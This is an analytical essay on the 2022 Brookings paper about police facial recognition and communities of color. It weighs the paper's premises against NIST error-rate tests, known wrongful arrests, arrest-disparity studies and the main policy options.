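# Caitlin Chin-Rothmann and Nicol Turner Lee on police facial recognition and communities of color

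## The 2022 paper and the structure of its argument

*Police Surveillance and Facial Recognition* is a policy paper by Nicol Turner Lee and Caitlin Chin (now Caitlin Chin-Rothmann), published by the Washington research organization Brookings in April 2022. It covers the technology that American police use to watch and identify people, especially facial recognition software, which turns a photo of a face into numbers and compares them with those of other photos. Turner Lee and Chin argue that such tools harm communities of color most, and that the clearest remedy open to Congress is a privacy law that binds private companies.

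Police use of facial recognition was already common when the paper appeared. Turner Lee and Chin cite a 2021 review in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that about 20 of the 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers used it. They also cite a 2016 estimate by Georgetown Law researchers that roughly one in four state and local police agencies had access to the technology. Some states and cities had set limits by 2022, but there were very few in federal law.

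### The authors, the occasion and the funding

In April 2022, Turner Lee was a senior fellow in Governance Studies at Brookings. Chin, a former research analyst there, had moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research organization, according to an article that month in the trade publication Biometric Update, *US continues lively debate over facial recognition and biometrics in law enforcement*.

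Turner Lee is a sociologist who worked in telecommunications policy before joining Brookings. Her staff profile, Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee*, lists earlier posts at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council and at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, where she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities. In 2023 she launched the AI Equity Lab at Brookings and finished serving on a National Academies commission on police use of facial recognition. Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation* page still listed her as the center's director in November 2026.

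Chin trained in public policy at Georgetown and worked mainly on federal and state privacy bills at Brookings. She and Turner Lee had already worked together on a 2020 proposal for a federal privacy law. At CSIS she turned to data brokers, companies that collect personal information from many sources and sell it or access to it, and she was the sole author of a report on them, *Surveillance for Sale* (Chin, 2023). CSIS now lists her as a former fellow on the page for its podcast episode *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Privacy and AI*.

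Chin-Rothmann and Turner Lee first presented their paper on April 8, 2022, at the American Bar Association's Antitrust Spring Meeting in Washington.

At the end of the paper, Brookings discloses that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft give it general, unrestricted support, and states that donations do not influence its findings. All six companies also appear in the text, and Chin-Rothmann and Turner Lee are willing to criticize them. They fault Amazon, for instance, for keeping its Rekognition software out of a federal accuracy test while licensing it to police. But they do not call for a ban on facial recognition, and they want rules under which companies could go on using and improving it "in appropriate contexts". Neither the criticism nor the choice of remedy settles whether the donations influenced the paper, though a skeptical reader would look for signs of influence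 in the remedy.

### How a police face search works

Police start a search with a photo of somebody they cannot name, perhaps a frame from a store camera or a picture from social media, and the photo is often poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* contrasts such searches with unlocking a phone or checking a passport, where the person cooperates, conditions are controlled and modern systems can be highly accurate. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) likewise says that the potential for very high accuracy depends on what police or others use the software for and whom they use it on.

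The software finds the face in the photo, converts it into numbers and compares those with the numbers for every face in a database. This is a one-to-many search: comparing one photo with a whole database to find out who the person may be. (A phone does something easier, since it only checks one face against its owner's.)

Who can turn up in a search depends heavily on which database police use. The FBI runs a system of criminal mugshots, used mostly by state and local police, and a separate unit that runs searches for the FBI's own cases, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains. That unit's searches can extend well beyond mugshots. By GAO's account from around the end of 2015, it could search, or ask others to search, databases belonging to the State and Defense departments and to 16 states. Police can also use a private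 company such as Clearview AI, which has copied billions of photos from public websites since 2017 and lets customers search them. Turner Lee and Chin put its collection at about 10 billion images, compared with some 640 million for the FBI.

A facial recognition search returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces and whose length the user sets in advance. GAO reported that state and local agencies could request from 2 to 50 photos from the FBI's mugshot system. If 50 photos show 50 different people, at least 49 show the wrong person. If the person police want is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, but a system set to return a fixed number will still return that many. Some systems reduce this problem by dropping faces below a minimum similarity score.

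In a Florida case described in the Brookings paper, police identified a Black man named Willie Allen Lynch through a face search that also returned four other people. In 2018 a state appeals court held that Lynch had no legal right to see the other four matches.

Facial recognition can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, which can put a stranger under suspicion. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, which leaves that person unidentified.

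Next, a person looks at the candidates. In FBI investigations, according to GAO, trained analysts compared the photos by eye and gave agents at most the top one or two. Even these are only investigative leads, which police must confirm with other evidence before making an arrest. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security explicitly advise against using a candidate as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, but their guidance is not binding on state and local police.

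The last step is an officer's decision, which can be wrong whatever the software did. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that police arrested Christopher Gatlin, with no corroborating evidence, after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The software returned a name from a photo too poor to identify anyone, and officers treated that name as an identification.

### The argument in five premises

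Turner Lee and Chin do not number their steps, but their case for a privacy law rests on five claims:

1. US surveillance has long fallen hardest on communities of color.
2. Facial recognition errs more often on their faces. The authors rely here on two studies of error rates, from 2018 and 2019.
3. Even accurate software would reproduce unequal policing. If police stop and arrest Black and Latino people more often, they will run more searches on them and store more of their mugshots.
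4. Police rely on private companies' data and software, which the law barely limits. An agency that would often need a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over someone's movements may be able to buy similar records from a data broker.
5. Congress has little power over local police but can regulate companies.

They conclude from these that Congress should pass a comprehensive privacy law. It would let people see and delete the data companies hold about them, and it would require data minimization, which means companies may collect, use and share only the data their original business purpose requires. They would add special rules for biometric data, such as face images, and audits of algorithms for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more heavily, whether or not anyone intended it.

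Premises 2 and 3 independently support the claim of disparate impact, so the argument still works if one of them fails. If vendors closed the accuracy gap, premise 3 would still give Congress a reason to act, a point the authors make when they consider software with near-perfect accuracy for every group. The argument depends more on premises 4 and 5. If police could do without the companies, or if Congress could simply legislate for every local department, a privacy law would no longer be the obvious tool.

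The step from premise 5 to the conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that limits on companies would reduce what police can actually do, and would do so where the unequal burden falls. The link is clear for Clearview, because police could find fewer people in its database if it held fewer photos. It is less clear for searches of government mugshots, because a company may supply the software but the police took the pictures. Turner Lee and Chin concede part of this when they call the law's effect on government surveillance "indirect—yet significant". Besides the privacy law, they recommend that federal agencies review the racial effects of their own surveillance and that state and local officers receive better training, including on racial bias.

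### The historical premise

The Brookings paper presents Premise 1 first and supports it with cases drawn largely from press reports. In the 1950s and 1960s, the FBI monitored leading civil rights era figures, including Malcolm X and Martin Luther King Jr., under two programs, Racial Matters and COINTELPRO. No clear rule kept agents from gathering intimate details of home life and relationships that had nothing to do with law enforcement.

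The wartime case is the one that most resembles the authors' later worry about companies. The government had watched Japanese Americans for years before the Second World War, with access to private communications and bank accounts. After 1941, Turner Lee and Chin write, it used census data to locate and detain 120,000 people. Families had answered the census for one purpose and the government turned their answers to another. Data minimization aims at exactly this sort of reuse. (The authors' version would bind companies, though, and the census was the government's own.)

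After September 11, 2001, the New York Police Department and the CIA spent more than six years watching Muslim neighborhoods, mosques, restaurants, stores and student groups. They listened in on conversations, took video and recorded license plates. Turner Lee and Chin describe the program as widely considered inaccurate and ineffective, and cite a 2012 Associated Press report that it had led to no terrorism cases. The mistake was to treat parking outside a mosque as a reason to record a license plate, even if the officer recorded it correctly.

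The China Initiative is the weakest of the four main examples. The Department of Justice launched it in 2018 to counter espionage and the theft of intellectual property, and ended it in February 2022. Turner Lee and Chin write that it led to several false arrests, and name Xi Xiaoxing, Guan Lei, Anming Hu and Sherry Chen. But their footnotes cite New York Times articles about Xi and Chen from 2015, three years before the program existed, and one of those articles reports that prosecutors had dropped the charges against Xi. Two of the four cases therefore cannot be results of the initiative, though they give the broader premise some support by suggesting that officials' suspicion of Chinese American scientists was older than the program. The initiative was also a campaign of investigations and prosecutions, so it is weaker evidence about surveillance tools than the other examples are.

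Facial recognition first appears in this history in 2015, when Baltimore police reportedly used it, along with aerial surveillance and location tracking, to identify people protesting the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died after an arrest.

These cases are good evidence for one claim, that officials tend to aim new tools at groups they already suspect. Between the 1940s and 2015, the technology changed from census returns to face searches, but the choice of target changed much less. That is a reason to expect officials to aim the next tool at groups they already suspect, too.

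"Hardest" is a stronger claim that cases alone cannot establish, because it requires a comparison with everyone else. The paper seldom makes that comparison here. For example, it reports that 18 percent of Muslim Americans in a 2017 Pew survey had been singled out by airport security, but gives no figure for other travelers. Better evidence would show how surveillance is distributed across a whole population. Radiya-Dixit and Toft Djanegara (2023), in *Race and Surveillance Brief*, a Stanford publication, offer some evidence of this kind, reporting that New York's security cameras are disproportionately located in non-white neighborhoods. They too conclude that surveillance has historically been used to police Black communities and other racialized groups. A fuller count would be unlikely to overturn the premise, but the paper does not provide one.

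This history cannot show how well a given tool works. The FBI's files on King would have been just as abusive if every line in them had been true, and the more accurate census data was, the more useful it was for internment. Finding out whether a face-matching program makes more mistakes on Black faces than on white ones requires tests in which the researchers already know who is in each photo.

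## Differences in error rates by race

Of the two studies behind Turner Lee and Chin's second premise, about unequal error rates, only the one from 2019 tested facial recognition.

### The 2018 study of gender classification

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft tested software that classifies faces as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and sorted them by skin type with a dermatologist's help. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

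The systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.0 to 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, with an error rate of 0.7 percent, so skin color alone did not determine the results. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the photos were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely, and found that error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women.

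These systems classified people by gender and did not identify them. Each sorted a single photo into one of two categories, without comparing it with any other. A program could misclassify a woman as a man and still correctly match two photos of her. Buolamwini and Gebru left open whether the gaps they found would persist in other tasks, including identification.

In the Brookings paper, Turner Lee and Chin give the figures right after describing three wrongful arrests, as evidence that "these technical inaccuracies are systemic", but they mention gender classification only in a footnote, as part of the study's title. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2 percent of an older photo collection called Adience and 53.6 percent of the collection Buolamwini and Gebru built to be balanced, but Turner Lee and Chin reverse these percentages. They also call the collections training data, when researchers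 used them for testing.

The study is still good evidence that large companies were selling face software with serious racial and gender gaps in error rates, but it does not measure how often a police search points to the wrong person.

### What NIST tested in 2019

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that regularly tests facial recognition, did measure that kind of error. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and photos taken at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so the researchers used country of birth for the others.

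They tested both one-to-one comparison, which checks whether two photos show the same person, and the one-to-many search that police use. Their main finding was that false positives varied far more between groups than false negatives did. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

The results for Black faces depend on both the task and the error:

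| Task | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one | Higher than for white faces with most algorithms, often by 10 to 100 times | Lowest of any group in mugshots, but higher in border photos for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
| One-to-many (mugshots only) | Higher for Black women with many algorithms, with no detectable difference in some | Usually slightly lower for Black men than for white men |

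For the one-to-many tests, Grother and colleagues built databases of mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One held 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, and another held equal numbers of Black men and Black women. They searched for people who were in the database and for people who were not. At the same setting, many algorithms produced roughly ten times as many false positives for Black women as for Black men. Differences between Black and white men were also common, but the researchers give no general figure for how large they were. This gap is awkward because the three wrongly arrested people in the Brookings paper are all Black men.

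In one-to-one comparisons of mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indian faces and also elevated for Asian faces. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photos affect these rates, though the study did not test causes. The published summary of the mugshot results has no separate category for Latino people, who are central to Turner Lee and Chin's argument. The nearest evidence is that people born in Central America had somewhat elevated false positive rates in one-to-one comparisons.

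### Where the paper's summary departs from the study

Turner Lee and Chin write that algorithms built in the United States made significantly more false positive and false negative errors on Black, Asian and Native American faces than on white faces. They cite a news release and two newspaper articles, not the study behind this finding.

The claim about false positives is correct for one-to-one comparison. In the release, NIST reports high rates for all three groups among US-developed algorithms. The claim about false negatives is right for Asian and American Indian people but wrong for Black people in mugshots, who had the lowest rate of any group. Grother and colleagues warn that the low rate may reflect how much time had passed between photos, since aging makes people harder to match.

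The mistake about false negatives does limited harm, because a missed match does not by itself lead to anyone being accused. The paper's omission of the type of search is a bigger problem. For one-to-many searches, the kind police run, the release reports higher false positives for African American women, though not with all algorithms. According to Grother and colleagues, differences in one-to-one comparison usually carry over to one-to-many search, but not always. The Brookings paper does not mention these exceptions.

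### From error rates to false leads

Suppose police search for people who are not in their database, using software that returns only faces above a minimum similarity score. If false positives occur in 0.1 percent of searches for one group and 0.3 percent for another (rates I invented for illustration), 10,000 searches for each group would produce 10 false leads for the first and 30 for the second.

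Police could raise the cutoff until the second group's rate fell to 0.1 percent. But a system normally applies one cutoff to everybody, so it would miss more true matches in both groups. One algorithm in the 2019 study missed half of the people who were in the database when its false positives were cut to 1 in 10,000 searches.

Without the cutoff, the software always returns the 20 most similar faces. Each of the 10,000 searches per group then returns 20 wrong people, or 200,000 wrong candidates per group. The threefold difference disappears from the software's output, and the number of false leads depends on the person who reviews the list. If reviewers wrongly accept someone in 1 percent of searches for one group and 3 percent for the other (these rates are also invented), police get 100 and 300 false leads, ten times as many as with the cutoff.

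Grother and colleagues likewise write that when an investigative search has no cutoff, differences between groups in the software's false positive rate are "immaterial". Human judgment matters instead, and they cite research showing that people are often poor at matching faces and that the race of both the reviewer and the person in the photo can affect the result.

The software can still influence that judgment. If it displays similarity scores, reviewers will tend to see higher ones for Black women. An earlier study of fingerprint examiners found little evidence that scores swayed them, but the order of the list did affect their errors. Grother and colleagues also suggest that when the search is for a Black woman, high-scoring strangers may sometimes push the correct match out of first place. The often-quoted factor of 10 to 100 is therefore a poor guide to how much more often police will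 pursue the wrong Black suspect, and the real disparity could be much smaller but still exist.

### The best algorithms

Defenders of the technology reply that police can buy better software. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020), the Security Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had false match rates above 1 percent for any demographic group. It added that six suppliers of one-to-many algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives, and that some of them supplied the FBI.

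The point about the six suppliers is strong, because Grother and colleagues did find such algorithms, from developers including Idemia and NEC, and one of NEC's was by many measures the most accurate they had tested. Racial differences in false positives are therefore an avoidable feature of facial recognition. Idemia's later results also support this conclusion. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in NIST's mugshot searches and in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives.

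The 1 percent figure is much less reassuring, because a false match rate describes a comparison of just two photos. A search of a million people involves, in effect, a million comparisons, so a 1 percent rate would produce about 10,000 false matches. Grother and colleagues give the rough relationship as

false match rate = false positive rate per search ÷ number of people in the database.

To limit false positives to one search in 100 against a million people, software can wrongly match only about one pair in 100 million.

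More recent results also show that error rates still differ far more across demographic groups in some algorithms than in others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers one-to-many searches of border photos. It highlights one algorithm with a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. In another result, apparently from a different algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

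Those ratios may partly reflect group size, since a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If false matches fall mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for size lowers the East Asian ratio to about 60 and raises the West African ratio to about 50. The women were also born abroad, so the results are only indirect evidence about Black and Asian Americans, but they do show that the choice of algorithm still matters a great deal.

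In slides with data through 2026, Grother describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy but lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. A police department that still runs software from several years ago does not benefit from later improvements.

### Clearview's record of independent testing

Turner Lee and Chin write that Clearview AI had not disclosed its error rates or voluntarily submitted its algorithm to NIST or another third party. Their source was a January 2020 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, and the statement about NIST was out of date when they published it in April 2022.

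Clearview entered NIST's one-to-one test in October 2021. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reports that it came 11th on mugshots and in the top five in every other category, but notes that police use the product for one-to-many searches instead. The following month Clearview entered the one-to-many test and placed among the top 10 of nearly 100 vendors. Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021) quotes that result from another article by Hill.

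These results weaken the paper's suggestion that Clearview's accuracy was unknown, but much of its concern about transparency remains. Weiss (2021), in *Despite Legal Troubles, Clearview Does Well*, reported 99 percent accuracy for every demographic group in the one-to-one test. Two groups can both reach 99 percent even if one has ten times the other's error rate, such as 0.5 percent against 0.05 percent. NIST's rankings also don't show the error rate of a real Clearview search. NIST tests algorithms that companies submit, not the finished products that police use, and its largest mugshot test searches 12 million people, while Clearview's customers search billions of photos.

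### Poor photos

Turner Lee (2024) accepted part of the industry's case in *Statement of Nicol Turner Lee*, her testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights. She said that bias is sometimes much lower in the most accurate algorithms, and that one test found an error rate below 0.1 percent. But she stressed that this depends on photo quality, among other factors. She cited error rates of 13 to 64 percent for live video and said that bias grows as errors increase.

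Turner Lee also gave a reason why poor photos might affect Black people more. For decades, Kodak calibrated its color film using pictures of white women, and dark skin came out badly. Digital cameras work differently, but she argued that weak cameras and bad lighting still produce worse images of people with darker skin.

The 2019 study partly supports her. In mugshots, which police take with standardized equipment, Black faces had the fewest false negatives. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false negatives than others. Less accurate algorithms also had larger gaps between groups. But with the best algorithms, false negatives stayed below 1 percent for almost every group even in the border photos, so better software can make up for much of the effect of poor photos.

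NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, helps explain the pattern. Bad lighting, such as underexposure of dark skin, mainly causes false negatives. False positives occur even in excellent photos, mostly because two people's faces are similar as the algorithm measures them. At first sight this undercuts Turner Lee's reply, since a false negative seems to protect a suspect.

When the software has no cutoff, a false negative for the culprit can become a false lead to somebody else, because the software still returns a list of candidates. Suppose the culprit is in the database, but poor photos cause the software to leave the culprit off the list in 5 percent of searches for one group and 10 percent for another. (These rates are also invented.) In 10,000 searches of each group, 500 lists for the first and 1,000 for the second would contain only the wrong people.

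The size of this effect in practice remains uncertain. Turner Lee's video figures, taken from a 2021 primer, are not broken down by race. Grother and colleagues used no surveillance video or internet photos, and they state that their results do not capture racial differences in such images. The best evidence on both sides therefore does not show how error rates differ by race in the photos police often start with.

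Some evidence from everyday use, rather than from posed photos, comes from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the company from using it in stores for five years and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The comparison is between stores, not individual customers of different races, and it concerns a pharmacy chain rather than the police.

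## Unequal effects of police use, even with accurate software

Turner Lee and Chin's third premise is that even error-free software could burden one racial group more than another, because police decide whom to search for and whose photos to keep. This is disparate impact, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a county's detectives compare every unknown suspect's photo with the county's mugshots. The rule applies regardless of race, but it will lead them to Black suspects more often if the county holds more mugshots of Black residents.

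Intentional discrimination requires officials to single out a group, as New York police did when they watched mosques after September 11. Unequal error rates are a software fault and only one possible cause of disparate impact. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has generally read the Constitution's equal protection guarantee to forbid only intentional discrimination, so people who allege only disparate impact need a statute that covers it.

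### Perfect software and a skewed database

Suppose facial recognition software always finds a person whose photo is in the database and otherwise returns no match. Two groups each have 100 offenders, all recorded by cameras. Police hold mugshots of 60 offenders from the first group and 20 from the second. When police run all 200 camera images through the software, they identify 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second.

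Police have accused nobody falsely, but offenders in the heavily photographed group run three times the risk of getting caught. That group committed half the crimes and accounts for three quarters of the identifications. If commanders use the resulting arrest figures to decide where to send patrols, they will send more officers to that group's neighborhoods, and those officers will take more mugshots. (A face search cannot add anyone new to the database by itself, since it finds only people who are already there.)

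The gap grows if police also search more often for one group. Say they run 80 percent of the pictures from the first group and 40 percent from the second. They then identify 48 people from the first group and 8 from the second, a ratio of six to one.

A defender of the software could answer that everyone identified is guilty, and that catching them helps their victims. The unfairness would then be in who gets away. If police run every picture, 40 offenders from one group and 80 from the other do. Police could shrink that difference by searching driver's license photos or Clearview's billions of web photos, which cover far more of the population than mugshots do, but this would expose nearly everyone to the searches. It also creates a problem for Turner Lee and Chin, because a privacy law that shrank Clearview's collection could push police back toward mugshots, where the skew is likely to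 be worse.

Because real software makes mistakes, the skew also affects innocent people. A search can wrongly match only people whose photos are in the database, so an old mugshot from a dropped charge puts a person at risk of being misidentified.

### How skewed are stops, databases and searches?

According to NAACP figures cited in the Brookings paper, police are five times as likely to stop a Black person as a white person, and Black and Latino people make up 32 percent of the population but 56 percent of those incarcerated. Those percentages imply that a Black or Latino person is about 2.7 times as likely as anyone else to be incarcerated.

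That is close to the invented ratio of three to one, but it measures incarceration, whereas police take mugshots at arrest, and many people they arrest never go to prison. The thought experiment also assumes equal rates of offending, while incarceration figures reflect both differences in policing and any differences in crime. Turner Lee and Chin attribute the overrepresentation to biased policing, but the NAACP figures alone are not enough to determine how much of it is due to that bias.

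Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) later published better evidence on this point in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*. They used anonymized phone data to map the movements of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 of the largest US cities. Police spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighborhood for each percentage point increase in its share of Black residents. At that rate, a neighborhood that is 60 percent Black would get about 18 percent more police time than one that is 10 percent Black. A disparity remained after they accounted for population density, socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for policing. Their result weakens the objection that police simply go where the crime is, though they did not study facial recognition.

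Figures on whom police search for are scarce. New Orleans police made 15 requests for face searches between October 2022 and July 2023, 14 for Black males and one for a Black female, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. They carried out 13 of the searches. Five produced possible identities, two of which were judged bad matches, and none led to an arrest. All of the requests were for Black people, but 15 is a very small number, and showing that police chose unequally would also require knowing the race of the suspects for whom they did not request a search.

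### The wrongful arrests

The three wrongly arrested men in the Brookings paper are Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Robert Williams. Turner Lee described their cases in more detail in her 2024 testimony.

Detroit police were looking for a student who had thrown and damaged a teacher's phone in 2019. They ran the teacher's video of the incident through facial recognition, which pointed to Oliver, and the teacher then picked him out of a photo lineup. Oliver had tattoos that the man in the video clearly lacked. Prosecutors charged him with felony larceny anyway, and the case ended only after a prosecutor and the teacher looked at the footage again.

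Parks's case began the same year, when a suspected shoplifter showed police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, a fake driver's license. State investigators ran a facial recognition search on its photo and got Parks's own license photo. A detective agreed that the two matched, and police obtained a warrant. Parks had been 30 miles away at a Western Union office and had a receipt to support his account. He spent at least 10 days in jail and about $5,000 on his defense, and the case was dropped after nine months.

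In Williams's case, the software returned him as one of several possible matches for a man who had stolen five watches from a Detroit store. Police showed six photos to a loss-prevention contractor for the store who had not seen the theft, and the contractor chose Williams. Officers arrested him in 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. Police had taken few steps to corroborate the match before getting a warrant (Jones 2026, *The Face of Criminality*).

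The software returned the wrong man every time, but in Williams's case this was roughly normal for a candidate list, since most people on any list are innocent. The officers' mistakes are harder to excuse. Even their attempts to confirm the matches were weak, because a face search returns people who resemble the culprit, and a witness may then pick the lookalike because of the same resemblance. Oliver's case suggests that this can happen even when the witness was present at the crime.

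Turner Lee counted six known wrongful arrests in March 2024, all of Black people. The other three were Randall Reid, jailed over purses stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited; Alonzo Sawyer, held for nine days over an assault on a bus driver near Baltimore; and Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for robbery while she was visibly pregnant, although the suspect in the photo was not. Five of the six were men, even though many search algorithms in the 2019 federal tests produced more false positives for Black women than for Black men. Error rates alone do not explain this pattern, and police probably search for men far more often.

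The highest published count of wrongful arrests based on false facial recognition matches is now 15, from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, which covers a suit Robert Dillon filed in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine in March, while ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Kimberlee Williams and at least 13 others. All of these are probably undercounts. For example, Williams was arrested in about 2021, but that arrest was not among the six cases known in 2024.

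Dillon is white, so the known victims are no longer all Black, though most still are. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, he told police he was more than 300 miles away when somebody tried to lure a child from a Florida McDonald's, but they relied on a face match to reject his alibi.

Of the people in these cases, Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, was held the longest. Police arrested her in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away. She spent nearly six months in jail, almost four of them in Tennessee (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026). Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee all along, and by her account she was released after a detective spent only five minutes discussing them. Fargo police admitted "a few errors" (Sottile,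 *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*), and the interim chief told A&E that the department had since adopted a formal policy on facial recognition. Lipps sued in September 2026, alleging that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

A false match can do harm beyond jail time. Oladeji (2026) reports in *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* that Jalil Richardson of Charlotte says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children because of one.

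The racial pattern in wrongful arrests could come from whom police search for or from errors in the software. If police mostly search for Black suspects, most wrongful arrests will be of Black people even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. The same pattern can appear when police search evenly but the software makes more errors on Black faces. Better software would fix only the disparity caused by unequal errors. Separating the two causes would require the number of searches by race, which nobody has published for the country as a whole.

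### Does facial recognition widen the gap in arrests?

Two studies approach the question through arrest statistics, which also include the many people whom police identify correctly.

In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared 1,136 US cities using data from 2016 alone. Cities that use facial recognition differ from those that do not, so the researchers estimated each city's likelihood of using it from its other characteristics and adjusted the comparison. They also modeled arrests directly. This "doubly robust" approach gives a sound estimate if either model is right, provided that the data include every relevant difference between cities. The technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, and so with a wider gap, mainly among adults.

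Johnson and colleagues write that the technology "contributes to" the disparity, but one year of data cannot establish this, because it does not show whether the gap widened after a city adopted the technology or was already wide. The drop in white arrests is also puzzling, since a new way to identify suspects would not obviously reduce arrests of anyone. Police may have shifted their attention, or the cities may have differed in some way that the data did not capture. Thaddeus Johnson, the lead author and a former police officer, said in Georgia State University's interview *Crime and Punishment* that the team could "only speculate" about causes. Among other possibilities, he suggested heavier deployment in Black neighborhoods and officers' tendency to defer to the software.

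*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, a 2024 study in the journal *Cities*, has a stronger design. It covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because cities adopted the technology at different times, the study can compare the change in a city after adoption with the change over the same period in cities that had not adopted it. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between cities. Adoption was followed by less homicide and other felony violence, and the racial gap in arrests for violent offenses did not widen.

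This method can confuse the effects of facial recognition with those of other changes, since a city that buys it may add cameras or change its patrols at the same time. Simple versions of the method can also mislead when an effect grows over the years, as this one reportedly did, because they may compare late adopters with early adopters where the effect is still growing. According to the study, its results held up in robustness tests.

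The two results can both be true if facial recognition widens the gap mainly in arrests for theft, fraud or drugs, which a study of violent offenses would miss. Several of the known wrongful arrests involved property crime, including those of Oliver, Robert Williams, Reid and Lipps. The *Cities* study is the better evidence on violent crime, and it counts against Turner Lee and Chin. The 2022 study gives their premise some support on other offenses, but a correlation from 2016 is weak evidence for a claim about police today.

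### Is bad procedure to blame?

Many defenders of facial recognition accept that the wrongful arrests were serious and blame the police work. Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson, who helped write the 2022 study, take this view in a later op-ed, arguing that the real problem is how police use the technology and that responsible use saves lives.

Turner Lee conceded to the commission that "faulty police procedures are largely to blame", and listed arrests without corroborating evidence, matches that no supervisor had approved and lineups shown to people who had not witnessed the crime. But she argues that even with better procedures, companies would still need to design the software fairly and police would still need to use and evaluate it fairly, since the consequences of errors fall mostly on marginalized groups.

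This reply is fairly weak for wrongful arrests, because few of these people would have gone to jail, whatever their race, if officers had always checked alibis and looked for tattoos. It is stronger for correct identifications, because officers in the thought experiment could follow every rule and still identify 60 offenders from one group and 20 from the other.

Detroit offers a partial test of stricter procedure. In 2019, the city adopted a policy that limited face searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions, but its officers still wrongly arrested Woodruff in 2023. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams led to tighter rules. Police ran 28 searches that year and nine in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that three of the nine concerned murders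 and three concerned aggravated assaults. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for error, but the department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so it is unknown whether the remaining ones are more reliable.

### Direct limits on police

Federal proposals have been narrow. The Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act, introduced in the Senate in 2019, would have required federal officers to get a warrant before using the technology to track a person in public for more than 72 hours. It never became law, and it would not have helped Oliver, Parks or Williams, because local police arrested them after one-time searches to identify a suspect.

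San Francisco went further in 2019, banning use by its police and other local agencies, and Boston, Portland, Oakland and Jackson, Mississippi, followed, according to the news site Coda Story. But support for bans was already weakening when the Brookings paper came out. A month later, Dave (2022) reported in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* that Virginia would end its year-old prohibition on local police use that July. New Orleans, where homicide reports had risen 67 percent in two years, lifted its ban the same month, and the nine months of searches without an arrest came soon afterward.

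The Kentucky General Assembly ordered a model policy on facial recognition for police by January 2024. Under the version from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a search result is only an investigative lead and does not establish probable cause. Police in Florence, Kentucky, reportedly had a similar rule. Alain Vizcay Osorio still spent time in jail after a 2024 arrest for check fraud, and he alleges that a detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied solely on a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

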